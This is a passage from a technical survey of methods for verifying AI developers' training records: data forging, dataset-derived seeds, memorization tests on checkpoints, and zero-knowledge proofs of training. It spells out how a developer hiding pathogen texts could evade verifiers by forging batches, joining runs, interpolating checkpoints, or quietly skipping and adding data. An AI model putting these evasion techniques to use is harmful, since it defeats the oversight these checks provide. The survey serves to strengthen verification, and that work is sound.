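Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, formalised this kind of substitution. Suppose a true record contains checkpoints $w_i$ and batches $x_i$ from dataset $D$. The forger keeps every checkpoint but replaces each batch with a batch $\tilde{x}_i$ from another dataset $D'$, so that

$$\lVert w_{i+1} - g(w_i, \tilde{x}_i) \rVert_2 \le \epsilon$$

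where $g$ is the training step and $\epsilon$ the verifier's tolerance. If this holds at every step, $D'$ explains the checkpoints as well as $D$ does.

In the one-weight model $f(x) = bx$, training on (0,0) and (1,1) with a step size of 0.1 moves $b$ from 0 to 0.1 and then to 0.19. The points (0,0) and (2,0.5) also move $b$ from 0 to 0.1, but if a forger uses them again for the next step, $b$ moves only to 0.16. To reach 0.19, the forger has to replace (2,0.5) with (2,0.65). A substitute that works at one checkpoint may fail at the next. A forger who wants to hide an example therefore has to find a working substitute each time the example appears.

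Thudi and colleagues were interested in unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model, for instance when a person asks a company to delete their records. With a forged record, the company could claim to have retrained without that person's data when it had done nothing. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) applied forging to membership inference, a way of using a model's behaviour to infer whether an item was in its training data. If such a test indicated that a particular document was in the training data, the developer could respond with a record that replays correctly and does not contain the document.

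Whether this would work depends on how small a forger can make the error. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Thudi and colleagues proved that batches from two datasets drawn from the same source become almost certain to match within any nonzero tolerance as the batches grow. This happens because averaging over more examples makes the gradients more alike. However, differences between random averages usually shrink only with the square root of the sample size, so a forger would need batches 100 million times larger to make them 10,000 times smaller through batch size alone.

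According to Suliman and colleagues, Baluta and colleagues objected that a verifier should not accept any error. With the original seeds, software and hardware, the computation is deterministic, so any difference points to cheating. Baluta and colleagues also proved that existing forging methods could not produce an exact match on the models they examined. Suliman and colleagues agree that zero tolerance is possible under those conditions but consider it unrealistic when the verifier lacks the original hardware. They argue that a forgery is dangerous if its error is about as large as ordinary hardware noise, and set out to measure both.

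### How large the errors are

Suliman and colleagues used four small networks: a fully connected network with 1,601 weights trained on a table of personal records, two image classifiers with 61,706 and about 5.7 million weights, and a transformer with 657,758 weights trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. They recomputed each checkpoint ten times to measure the noise, then forged batches by searching the remaining training data for examples that gave nearly the same update.

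The noise depended on the number format. With float32, which stores each number in 32 bits, the largest error was around $10^{-6}$. The 16-bit formats float16 and bfloat16 are faster but less precise, and the largest errors were about $7 \times 10^{-5}$ and $6 \times 10^{-4}$. The errors from forging were usually much larger:

| Examples replaced in the batch | Number format | Error from forging compared with the largest noise |
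|---|---|---|
| All | float32 or float16 | At least 10,000 times as large |
| All | bfloat16 | About 100 times as large |
| One in 2,000 | float32 | From about 10 to nearly 100,000 times as large |
| One in 100 | bfloat16 | From about the same to 10 times as large |

Hiding one example by replacing it with another is easier in a large batch, because the other examples stay the same and dominate the average gradient. It is also easier when the model already predicts the hidden example well. An example with low loss contributes little to the update, so another low-loss example can take its place. Early in training, the loss is usually high and a good substitute is hard to find.

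For the hypothetical chat model, these results suggest that hiding a whole corpus of pathogen texts would be much harder than hiding one document. If the corpus filled entire batches, the substitutes would probably fail verification by a wide margin. Scattering the texts one to a batch would make each substitution easier but require many more of them, and a verifier who samples several batches needs only one failure to detect the forgery. However, nobody in this dispute tested a large language model, and such models often train in the low-precision formats that make forgery easiest.

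Suliman and colleagues conclude that existing forgeries cannot fool a verifier who has measured the noise carefully. Measuring it is difficult when the developer and verifier use different chips. For the smaller image classifier, a verifier testing only on an RTX 4090 GPU might observe errors of $10^{-8}$ and use that as the tolerance. An honest developer who trained on a Tesla V100 could then fail the check, because errors between the two chips reached $10^{-6}$ in one setup. If the verifier raised the tolerance to $10^{-6}$, it would accept the honest record but also allow a forger errors 100 times as large.

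### Can a forgery match exactly?

Bit-for-bit replay removes the tolerance, so a forger would need different data that produces exactly the same update. Suliman and colleagues prove that this is impossible for a fully connected classifier that trains on one example at a time, if each example has a single definite label. It can be possible with larger batches, because changes to several examples can cancel out.

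One of their forgeries shows why. The batch contains 32 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, so the forger can adjust 25,088 values. The network's first layer has only 8 units. Keeping the output of those units the same for every image takes $8 \times 32 = 256$ equations and leaves everything computed in the later layers unchanged. Keeping the first layer's gradient unchanged takes another $8 \times 784 = 6{,}272$. There are far more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many altered batches give the same gradient. With 31 or more units in the first layer, the equations would outnumber the unknowns and this argument would no longer work.

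The solutions must also be valid data. A pixel in an ordinary image file is a whole number from 0 to 255, but the equations can produce fractions and negative numbers. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient method for finding a solution with only valid pixels, and they conjecture that no such method exists. Text restricts the forger similarly, because a token cannot be changed by a small fraction.

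This is still a conjecture, and better methods may appear. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) accepts that exact forging is unrealistic when computers use fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of decimal places, but argues for studying forgeries that depend less on numerical precision. It analyses which data can serve as a forgery in linear regression and one-layer networks, and extends its bounds to training in batches. These models are much simpler than the ones a safety verifier would examine.

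### A data order the developer cannot choose

Much of this trouble comes from letting the developer specify the batches after it knows the checkpoints. Fang and colleagues recommend that the developer make a timestamped commitment to its data. But committing to the dataset alone does not fix which examples went into which batch. A developer could commit to a harmless dataset $D'$, secretly train on $D$, and then search $D'$ for batches that match the checkpoints. If $D'$ had a million examples, the developer could choose any 100 of them for each batch.

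Choi and colleagues take this choice away by calculating the order from the data itself:

1. The developer fingerprints each of the $n$ examples with a public function $H$. The fingerprint of example $d_i$ is $h_i = H(d_i)$.
2. It joins the fingerprints in their original order, adds a 32-bit number $r$ of its own choosing, and fingerprints the result to get the seed:

$$s = H(h_1 \circ h_2 \circ \cdots \circ h_n \circ r)$$

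3. It feeds the seed into two public random-number generators. One produces the starting weights, and the other shuffles the dataset.
4. It sets aside the last examples in the shuffled order for testing and trains on the rest in that order.
5. The verifier recomputes the seed from the fingerprints and checks that the starting weights and the reported order agree with it.

The symbol $\circ$ means joining one string to the end of another. Nobody can predict how a cryptographic fingerprint will change when its input changes. If a developer alters one bit of $d_2$, $h_2$ becomes an unrelated string, which changes the joined string and therefore the seed. With four examples, the order might change from 3, 1, 4, 2 to 2, 4, 3, 1.

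Suppose a forger finds a harmless text that would produce the right update at step 500 and puts it into the dataset. Changing the dataset changes the seed, which probably moves the text to another step and assigns different examples to step 500. The starting weights also no longer match the first checkpoint. The forger can try again with another small change, but each attempt gives an unrelated shuffle, and even 1,000 examples have about $4 \times 10^{2567}$ possible orders. Choi and colleagues say that making the seed depend on the dataset also rules out the forged records of Kong and colleagues.

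The developer still has a little control over the data order through $r$, which Choi and colleagues included so that a developer could run several experiments on the same data. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion values, which is far too few to find a particular order but may be enough to find one with a simpler property. For example, the developer might want ten particular examples to fall in the last tenth of training. A random shuffle of a large dataset does this about once in 10 billion tries, so searching every value of $r$ would succeed with a probability of about 35%. Taking $r$ from a public beacon after the developer has committed to the data would prevent this search.

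The seed also protects against invented data. A forger has to know the weights at a given point in training to design an example that moves them in a chosen direction, but these weights depend on a seed that does not exist until the dataset is complete. Choi and colleagues concede that someone might find examples that move the weights in the same direction almost regardless of their current values, but they knew of no way to make them.

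### Where the seed helps less

Protection against forged starting weights depends on different starts leading to different final weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is true of most neural networks. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of 100 units can be arranged in about $9 \times 10^{157}$ equivalent ways, each at a different place in weight space, and training from a random start could end near any of them. A forger would therefore have to try an impractical number of seeds to find one that leads to a chosen set of weights.

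The argument fails for linear models, where training leads to about the same result from any starting weights. In the one-weight example, training on either dataset A or dataset B takes $b$ to 1 from any starting value, so a random start would not help the verifier tell them apart. Choi and colleagues considered the seed a sufficient defence, so they left attacks on the starting weights and invented data out of their experiments. The defence therefore depends on reasoning that nobody has proved and that their experiments did not test.

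The seed offers less protection against false records in fine-tuning, because it can determine the data order but not most of the starting weights, which come from a base model. The verifier needs to know that the base model is the one declared, and may also need a record of its training. For the chat model, certifying the data order of the safety fine-tuning would not show whether the pretraining data included pathogen texts.

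The seed also does not stop a developer from training on the declared data in the right order while adding batches of undeclared data. Choi and colleagues treat this as a failure of faithfulness, which the verifier can detect by replay if it happens to pick an affected segment. A verifier also cannot add the seed to a finished run.

### The missing proof

Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently prove a replay scheme of this kind secure. One difficulty is setting the tolerance. They prove that for any share of honest steps a verifier wants to accept, there is a smallest tolerance that does so, but nobody knows how to calculate it because the noise depends on the hardware and software. That tolerance could also be too loose to exclude enough forgeries, in which case no tolerance would work.

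A verifier who checks only some of the steps can be sure of the whole record only if those steps are guaranteed to include a bad one whenever the record contains any. Fang and colleagues know of no way to find such a subset that is smaller than the full record. Random sampling doesn't require one, but it detects a bad step only with some probability.

The most basic open question is whether having the final weights reduces the computation needed to construct a valid record that leads to them. Fang and colleagues could not find a way to do this, but they trace the question to unsolved problems in the theory of how neural networks learn. The exact-replay methods developed since then can remove the tolerance problem, but they do not answer this question. A proof that forgery always takes as much computation as training would be enough only for someone worried about model theft, because a safety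 verifier needs to know that a developer with a larger budget would fail too.

*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tries to replace case-by-case defences with a formal analysis. It divides the forgeries that existing checks miss into those that manipulate the training algorithm and those that fabricate data. A manipulated algorithm might, for example, pull the weights toward the stolen model while appearing to train normally. Chang and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that such a program's checkpoints depend less on the training data than honest checkpoints do.

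Chang and colleagues propose a test for false training records that does not require the original data. The verifier creates artificial images that would produce a similar sequence of checkpoints, trains new networks on them, and measures how accurately those networks classify real images. Images made from an honest record should contain more useful information than images made from a forged one. The researchers tested this on three kinds of image classifier and two datasets, with seven forged records in each case. When the verifier created the largest number of images, the networks trained on images from the honest record were always the most accurate, with 1.07 to 1.41 times the accuracy of the best forgery. With fewer images, a forgery sometimes led to higher accuracy, and in the worst case the honest record's accuracy was only 0.54 times the forgery's.

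The proof assumes, as Jia and colleagues did, that the forger uses less computation than the honest trainer. The test also picks the best of several competing records, which suits an ownership dispute where one claimant is honest. A safety verifier usually has only the suspected developer's record, with no honest record of the same model to compare it with. Chang and colleagues also assume that the training program comes in a form the verifier cannot easily inspect. A safety verifier could insist on readable code and look for a term that pulls the weights toward a target, but that would not reveal whether the developer had reported the right data.

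## Memorization tests on checkpoints

A verifier who has fixed the data order in advance still has to check whether the developer followed it. Replay can settle this for the segments the verifier reruns, but it takes a lot of compute. In the GPT-2 experiment of Choi and colleagues, replaying one of the 18 segments took 5.6% of the compute used for the original training. A forger could therefore invent a few checkpoints and hope that the verifier replays other parts of the run.

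Choi and colleagues designed a test that takes little enough computation to run on every segment. It works because a language model temporarily overfits to data it has just trained on, so its loss falls further on those texts than on similar texts it has never seen. Measuring a loss takes about a third as much computation as a gradient step, and the verifier needs to measure only a small sample of each segment. The verifier also doesn't need the same chips as the developer, because the rounding differences that spoil an exact replay should barely change an average loss.

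### The memorization score

Let $L(d, W)$ be the loss on an item $d$ of a model with weights $W$, and let $D_v$ be a validation set, meaning items of the same kind that the developer set aside and did not train on. The memorization score is the average loss on the validation set minus the loss on the item:

$$M(d, W) = \operatorname*{mean}_{d' \in D_v} L(d', W) - L(d, W)$$

A high score may simply mean that the text is easy to predict. A standard software licence, for example, could have a low loss even if the model never trained on that particular copy. The verifier can correct for this by looking at how much the score rises between neighbouring checkpoints:

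$$\Delta M(d, i) = M(d, W_i) - M(d, W_{i-1})$$

The one-weight model $f(x) = bx$ shows how the score behaves. Suppose $b$ starts at 1, the step size is 0.1, the loss is squared error, and the validation points are (1, 0.7) and (1, 1.3). The developer trains on (1, 1.2) and then on (1, 0.8).

| Time of measurement | $b$ | Mean validation loss | Loss on (1, 1.2) | Score of (1, 1.2) | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
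| Start | 1 | 0.0900 | 0.0400 | 0.0500 | |
| After training on (1, 1.2) | 1.04 | 0.0916 | 0.0256 | 0.0660 | +0.0160 |
| After training on (1, 0.8) | 0.992 | 0.0901 | 0.0433 | 0.0468 | −0.0192 |

The score is positive from the start because this point happens to lie closer to the line than the validation points do. It peaks right after the step that used the point, and the next step pulls $b$ back. With only one weight, the trace disappears immediately. A large network can keep part of it while learning from other data, so the score fades more slowly. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies which found that the probability a language model gives to a text usually rises sharply after the model first trains on it and then drifts back toward the average.

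An item used in segment $i$ should have its highest score at checkpoint $i$, because the model hasn't trained on the item at earlier checkpoints and its memorization of the item has started to fade by later ones.

The developer must not be allowed to choose the validation items. If it could pick texts whose loss hardly ever falls, even items it never trained on would seem memorized by comparison. The dataset-derived seed prevents this because it also determines which items the developer sets aside.

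### Matching data to checkpoints

Choi and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 on GPT-2 and Pythia models. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, for just under one pass through the data. They also used models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights from Pythia, a family of open models made by the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI published the exact data order along with the checkpoints.

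They plotted the average scores in a grid, with a row for each segment and a column for each checkpoint. When the reported data was true, the highest score in each row generally fell at the checkpoint immediately after that segment, so the peaks formed a diagonal. For GPT-2, a marginal effect was present even at the first checkpoint. The diagonal disappeared when they grouped the data by a random order that the developer had not used.

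Most items in a segment had an above-median jump at the matching checkpoint, so the pattern did not come from a few strongly memorized texts. This is why a 1% sample was usually enough to show the diagonal, and a 0.1% sample was enough for the Pythia model with 1 billion weights.

The same property gives a statistical test of the data order. The verifier estimates the median jump at checkpoint $i$ among items from the whole training set. If the developer did not use the claimed items in segment $i$, each has about a 50% chance of exceeding that median. Suppose the verifier samples 100 of the claimed items and 70 exceed it. Chance alone would produce 70 or more only about 0.004% of the time, so the verifier can be confident that the claimed data fits the checkpoint better than a random selection would. Combining the counts from all checkpoints would require fewer items from each.

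The test can place an item in a segment but cannot determine where in the segment it occurred. If a developer saved only one checkpoint per pass through the data, every segment would contain the same items, whatever their order. Choi and colleagues therefore require at least two checkpoints per pass.

### A bound on skipped data

A segment can pass the order test even if the developer skipped much of it. If the chat model's developer claimed to have trained on 100,000 safety dialogues but used only half of them, the average jump would still be well above that of unseen texts. A developer might do this to save money while getting credit for more safety training than it did.

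Choi and colleagues use the items with the smallest jumps to estimate how much data a developer could have skipped. The verifier chooses a cutoff, such as the jump that 10% of validation items fall below. Items the developer trained on should rarely fall below this cutoff. Skipped items should fall below it about as often as validation items do, because the model was trained on neither.

Let $\kappa$ be the share of claimed items that the developer skipped. Let $F_{\text{claimed}}$ be the share of all the claimed items below the cutoff, $F_{\text{used}}$ the share among those it actually used, and $F_{\text{val}}$ the share among validation items. Then

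$$F_{\text{claimed}} = \kappa F_{\text{val}} + (1-\kappa) F_{\text{used}} \ge \kappa F_{\text{val}}$$

The inequality holds because the second term cannot be negative. Dividing by $F_{\text{val}}$ gives the bound:

$$\kappa \le \frac{F_{\text{claimed}}}{F_{\text{val}}}$$

If 4% of the claimed items and 10% of the validation items fall below the cutoff, the developer skipped at most 40% of the claimed items. But it may have skipped none, because some items fall below the cutoff even though the model trained on them. The less often this happens, the more informative the bound is. The following table compares a model that memorizes strongly, so that 0.4% of the items it trained on fall below the cutoff, with one that memorizes weakly, so that 4% do.

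| Share really skipped | Bound, strong memorization | Bound, weak memorization |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 40% |
| 5% | 8.8% | 43% |
| 50% | 52% | 70% |
| 95% | 95.2% | 97% |

A bound of 40% is therefore normal for an honest developer of the second model but highly suspicious for the first. A verifier can find the normal bound for a model by honestly replaying a few segments and calculating it from the results.

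The derivation assumes that removing the skipped items does not change the cutoff. Choi and colleagues note that the inequality holds even if this is wrong, since the second term still cannot be negative. The more important assumption is that the developer skipped items at random. If the developer instead skipped the half of the safety dialogues that most resembled the other half, training on the ones it kept would also lower the loss on the ones it skipped. If only 2% of the skipped dialogues then fell below the cutoff, and none of the kept ones did, the bound would be 10% although the developer had skipped 50%. A verifier can make it harder to hide omissions this way by using validation items that closely resemble the claimed ones, such as other safety dialogues.

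Sampling adds further error. If the developer skipped 5% of a segment and every item it used left a strong trace, about 0.5% of the claimed items would fall below the cutoff, or five on average in a sample of 1,000. A verifier who happened to draw three would calculate a bound of 3%, below the true 5%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that some of their own estimates were too low in this way, so the "bound" is better understood as an estimate that is usually too high.

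Choi and colleagues tested the bound on GPT-2 by skipping 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of the data. They calculated it from 1% samples, using 20 random seeds. The bound was close to zero for honest segments and consistently distinguished them from segments with skipped data, even at 5%. It was also tight for the Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion weights, but not for the one with 70 million. Spacing the checkpoints further apart loosened the bound only a little. With a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, it was about 5% for honest training of the largest Pythia model.

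### Joined runs

A developer that wants to hide part of a run can report the beginning of one run and the end of another. For the chat model, it might carry out a clean run and report only the first part. It might then start a second run on pathogen texts, continue it on permitted data, and report only the later checkpoints.

Choi and colleagues simulated this by switching from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint. The two runs had different weights, so the record showed an unusually large change between two neighbouring checkpoints. A verifier can find such a change by plotting the distance $\lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert_2$ for every segment, which takes almost no computation. Jia and colleagues had already used these plots in ownership disputes to look for joins.

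The memorization grid provided separate evidence. A checkpoint normally scores high on its latest segment and lower, but still raised, on earlier ones. After the switch, the scores for all segments before the join dropped abruptly because the second run had never trained on that data. A verifier who looked only at the latest segment could miss the switch, since the second run may have trained on that segment.

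A more careful developer could train the second run on all the declared data as well as the pathogen texts. The older traces would then be present, and the verifier would have to rely on the large movement at the join.

### Interpolated checkpoints

The developer can hide that movement by inserting invented checkpoints. If $W_A$ is the last checkpoint from the first run and $W_B$ the first from the second, it can report several points on the straight line between them:

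$$W = aW_B + (1-a)W_A$$

Suppose the two checkpoints are 10 units apart and an ordinary segment moves the weights by 1 unit. Interpolating nine evenly spaced points between them would split the jump into ten steps of ordinary size. *PoLO* (2025), which proposes a rival scheme based on a chain of watermarks in the weights, lists interpolation among the attacks that can get past checks on weight distances.

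Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 to its fifth checkpoint, then interpolated between that checkpoint and a final one. By choosing the points carefully, they could make the validation loss change as smoothly as it would in real training. But the interpolated checkpoints showed no memorization of the segments that supposedly produced them, and a 1% sample was enough to show this. They got the same result when they interpolated between the 67th and 80th checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model.

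A forger could respond by training each invented checkpoint briefly on the data claimed for it. Choi and colleagues mention this countermeasure and suggest that the extra training would change the weights enough to be visible in the weight-change plot, but they did not test this. The forger would have to train on nearly all of the claimed data, because the verifier chooses the sample afterward and could use the bound on skipped data to detect large omissions. The forgery would then take about as much compute as honestly training on those segments, which a developer hiding forbidden data might accept.

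### Undeclared data

The memorization test can easily miss undeclared training data, because the verifier can measure the loss only on texts it knows about. If a developer trains on everything it declared and adds secret data, the declared items still show the usual signs of memorization. The 50% of extra web text and the 5% of computer code that Choi and colleagues detected by replay made no visible difference to the memorization scores.

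Both additions produced a spike in the weight-change plot, so a verifier would know which segment to replay. Extra training steps usually move the weights further, and unfamiliar data such as code can move them in a new direction.

Smaller additions are harder to see in the weight-change plot. If updates were all the same size and moved in unrelated directions, the total distance would grow with the square root of the number of steps. An addition of 50% would lengthen the movement by about 22%, but an addition of 3% would lengthen it by only 1.5%. These figures are rough because real updates don't meet either condition. Choi and colleagues tried an addition of one thirty-second, or about 3%, on the smallest Pythia model, placing it in the first, middle or last segment. Replay distinguished the altered segments from honest ones, but they note a visible spike in the plot only for the middle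 segment.

Replay can therefore detect some added data that the verifier would not have suspected from the plot. The verifier also needs to know how far the weights should have moved, which changes as the learning rate rises and falls. The random replays that guard against cheating in every segment also provide this baseline. If 9 of 18 segments contained enough extra data for replay to detect, three random replays would include at least one of them about 90% of the time, compared with 17% if only one segment did.

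A developer might also skip as much declared data as it secretly adds, to keep the number of training steps the same. This can remove the spike, but the model will then show no sign of having memorized the skipped items. A large swap should show up in the bound, but a small one could escape both checks. In the example of strong memorization, skipping 1% of the data would raise the bound from 4% to about 5%, a change that sampling error could easily hide. A few hundred pathogen papers scattered through a pretraining run would be much less than 1% of the data.

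A verifier who suspects that the developer trained on a particular corpus, and who has a copy of it, could also calculate the jump for those texts at every checkpoint and compare it with the jump for similar texts that could not have been used, such as papers published after the training ended. The comparison texts would need to be close to the corpus in subject and style, because training on any biology texts tends to lower the loss on all of them. This should be easier than membership inference from finished weights alone, because the verifier has the loss from before and after each segment. Choi and colleagues did not include such a test in their experiments, and it would not detect a corpus that the verifier had not thought of.

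### Costs and false alarms

With 1% samples, Choi and colleagues calculate that their new tests cost 1.3% as much as the original training. For each segment, the verifier measures the loss on a sample of the claimed items at two checkpoints. It also measures the loss on a validation sample and on a sample from the rest of the training data. The validation losses at the previous checkpoint are already available from the previous segment. This makes four sets of measurements, each covering 1% of the data at a third of the cost of training on it:

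$$4 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.013$$

The figure does not include replay or the full grid of tests that a verifier would want when looking for joined runs. With the same sample size, testing every GPT-2 segment at all 18 checkpoints would take about 6% of the original training computation.

Choi and colleagues use the tests that need little compute to decide which training segments to replay. The verifier selects a segment if its data fits the checkpoint no better than random data, if the upper bound on skipped data is too high, if the validation loss changes abruptly, or if the weights moved an unusual distance. It also selects some segments at random, then replays all the selected segments. A failed memorization test therefore usually leads to a replay before anyone accuses the developer of cheating.

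Most of the tests' thresholds were left to future work, so it is unclear how often an honest developer would trigger a replay. False alarms could quickly use up the compute that the tests save. If the tests wrongly flagged 5% of honest segments, a run with 18 segments would have about one false alarm, and replaying that segment would take more than four times as much compute as all the memorization tests. Saving checkpoints more often would shorten each replay but produce more segments to test.

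Replay can also be impractical if the developer uses proprietary chips that the verifier cannot obtain. Choi and colleagues suggest, only as a direction for research, that the developer could retrain a chosen segment on its own machines and save checkpoints more often. The verifier would then apply the tests that need little compute to the shorter segments and, if necessary, ask the developer to divide suspicious ones further. This would require some way to stop the developer from altering the second run, since the developer would know which segment was under suspicion.

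### Where the traces are weak

Low learning rates weaken the test. For a plain gradient step on a batch with gradient $g$, the loss on that batch falls by approximately

$$\eta \lVert g \rVert_2^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In the GPT-2 run, the learning rate rose to 0.0006 and then fell to a tenth of that by the end. With the same gradient, a step at the end would lower the loss by only a tenth as much as a step at the peak. The optimizers in common use complicate this calculation, but Choi and colleagues did find weaker memorization late in training. In the last 18 checkpoints of the Pythia model with 70 million weights, the jumps for trained and unseen items overlapped closely. In the model with 1 billion weights, the effect was still clear at the end.

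*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) studies how well a finished model predicts its own training data, depending on when each part appeared in the run. AdamW, a common optimizer for language models, makes the weights a kind of moving average of past updates. The learning rate and the weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights, help determine how far back that average reaches. For a given learning-rate schedule, this timescale largely controls how the finished model's loss varies with the age of the data. These results suggest that a verifier should set its thresholds separately for each training recipe, although they concern final weights and do not directly predict the jump between two neighbouring checkpoints.

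The end of training is particularly important for the chat model because the developer says it did the safety fine-tuning then. Fine-tuning often uses low learning rates, which would make the traces fainter, and small datasets, which would leave the verifier fewer items to sample. Choi and colleagues tested the method only on pretraining, so their results provide little evidence of how well it would work on safety fine-tuning.

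After several passes over the same data, a model already predicts each item unusually well, so training on it again may produce only a small jump for the tests to detect. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 for two passes with a different random order in each, and the pattern appeared in both. However, they warn that the tests may need changes for models that go through a smaller dataset many times, as image models often do. Duplicate texts could cause a similar problem within a single pass, because the model might already have trained on another copy of an item. EleutherAI had removed duplicates from the data used to train the Pythia models in Choi and colleagues' experiments.

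In reinforcement learning, the data does not exist before training, and the memorization score would be hard to interpret even if the developer recorded every output. Training makes low-reward outputs less likely, so the model's loss on them should rise instead of fall. A verifier would need to know each output's reward and test whether the loss changed in the direction that the reward implies. The method as Choi and colleagues designed it therefore does not cover reinforcement learning, which is a growing part of modern training.

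### Later evidence

Few researchers appear to have retested these results. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses the method of Choi and colleagues as a baseline for Liu and Sharma's own system, which records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every step and replays a random 1% of the steps. They simulated developers who substituted, added or removed data, with the changes spread evenly through the run. The method of Choi and colleagues detected these changes less often than theirs and could not reliably detect additions.

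The result for additions is unsurprising because Choi and colleagues had reported the same weakness. The lower rates for substituted and removed data are more informative, but the comparison favours the newer system. Liu and Sharma were promoting a competing product. They were also particularly interested in amounts of data just large enough to poison a model, whereas Choi and colleagues had aimed to catch developers who misreported a substantial share of their data. Finally, Liu and Sharma describe the baseline as a statistical check, which suggests that they left out the weight-change plots and replays meant to accompany it.

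There is better evidence that the underlying effect persists in larger models. Kuditipudi and colleagues found traces of training order in finished Pythia and OLMo models with up to 12 billion weights, even after further fine-tuning. Traces that survive to the end of training must also have been present at earlier checkpoints, which is encouraging for the memorization test. But this evidence is indirect, because the study did not measure jumps between neighbouring checkpoints or try to detect false records. Choi and colleagues tried their method only on models with up to 1 billion weights, and a developer determined to defeat it would have had three years since then to study it.

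## Verification without full disclosure

Replay and memorization tests require a developer to share its data, its checkpoints or both. A developer willing to be verified may still refuse, because anyone who copies the weights has the product and the training data may be private, licensed or dangerous. It can instead prove mathematically that its hidden data and weights satisfy a public rule, or let a sealed-off part of a processor examine them and report only the result.

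### Proving a hidden training step

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret numbers that make it true. In the one-weight model $f(x) = bx$, the developer could publish the step size $\eta$ and fingerprints of the weight before a step, the weight after it and the two data points. It would then prove that it knows numbers which match all the fingerprints and satisfy

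$$b' = b - \eta\,[x_1(bx_1 - y_1) + x_2(bx_2 - y_2)]$$

The verifier learns that the developer computed the step correctly, but learns neither the weights nor the data.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) extends this to a whole LoRA run. Before training, the developer commits to the starting weights, the dataset and a description of the training program, including the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule. The batches, the model's internal activity and the optimizer's running averages stay secret. For each step, the developer proves that the batch came from the committed dataset and that the update followed the optimizer's equations. Each proof contains the fingerprints of the states before and after the step, so the proofs form a chain. The developer then compresses the chain into one short proof of the entire run.

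Unlike sampled replay, this covers every step, so a developer who altered a single update out of a million could not complete the chain.

The verifier can check such a proof quickly because the developer rewrites its calculation as a claim that certain polynomials are equal. The polynomials $3x+2$ and $2x+5$ agree only at $x = 3$, so comparing them at a random point from a huge range will almost certainly show that they differ. More generally, two different polynomials of degree $d$ in one variable agree at no more than $d$ points. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system later renamed VeriLoRA, draws the points from about $2^{254}$ values, so the chance of accepting a false claim is negligible. The developer has to commit to the polynomials before the point is chosen, so it cannot adjust them to suit the point.

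Some operations in a language model, such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, do not reduce to short polynomials. For these, Liao and colleagues use public tables of 65,536 entries, and the developer proves that every input-output pair it used appears in the tables. They split each softmax input into five segments and look up each one separately.

The proofs also work with whole numbers, but ordinary training uses floating-point numbers. Akgül and colleagues therefore convert values to a fixed number of binary places and accept small deviations. In their tests, this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%. They acknowledge that a loose tolerance weakens the guarantee, so a developer might be able to hide small changes within the tolerance, as in approximate replay.

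### From logistic regression to language models

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023) formalised the idea and presented a practical protocol for logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per input feature. The experiment used 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. Processing the data took the prover close to an hour, and the final phase took under ten minutes. The complete proof was almost 350 megabytes, less than a tenth of the dataset's size.

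Proving training is much harder for deep networks, because each step runs forward and then backward through many layers. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 system called Kaizen needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10 million weights. LoRA has since made some proofs feasible for much larger models, because the developer has to prove updates to only a few of the weights.

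| System | What the developer proves | Model | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* | A whole training run | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | About an hour, then under 10 minutes | About half a minute |
| Liao and colleagues | One LoRA step on one example | 3 to 13 billion weights | 278 to 803 s | 1.9 to 3.7 s |
| Akgül and colleagues | One LoRA step | No base model named in the setup | 17 to 31 s | 0.008 s |
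| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's loss on 512 tokens | 1.1 to 13 billion weights | 41 to 131 s, plus commitments | Under 0.5 s |

The times for Liao and colleagues include both the proof (122 to 249 seconds) and the commitments it needs (156 to 554 seconds), all on one A100 GPU. At these rates, proving a run of 10,000 examples, taken one at a time, would take about 32 days for the smallest model and 93 days for the slowest. For comparison, the 100-step fine-tuning run that Xia and colleagues replayed took about six minutes on a model with 7 billion weights. More GPUs could prove different steps in parallel, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the total work.

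The much lower figures from Akgül and colleagues warrant caution. They report a batch size of 64, which would mean about a quarter of a second per example, roughly a thousandth of the lowest figure from Liao and colleagues. A very small base model could explain much of the difference, but without knowing its size, nobody can say how long the system would take on a model that a safety verifier cares about. Independent measurements on a named model would settle this.

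Neither system makes it practical to prove how a large language model was pretrained. Akgül and colleagues say that even fine-tuning all of a model's weights still takes a lot of computation to prove, and pretraining changes all of them over far more data.

### Hidden data and its labels

Akgül and colleagues' system focuses more than earlier systems on where the data came from. Each entry in its commitment includes the example's source and licence, a fingerprint of the code that prepared it, and a policy label. The developer can prove that a run stayed within a quota, such as no more than 5% medical texts in each pass, without revealing which texts it used.

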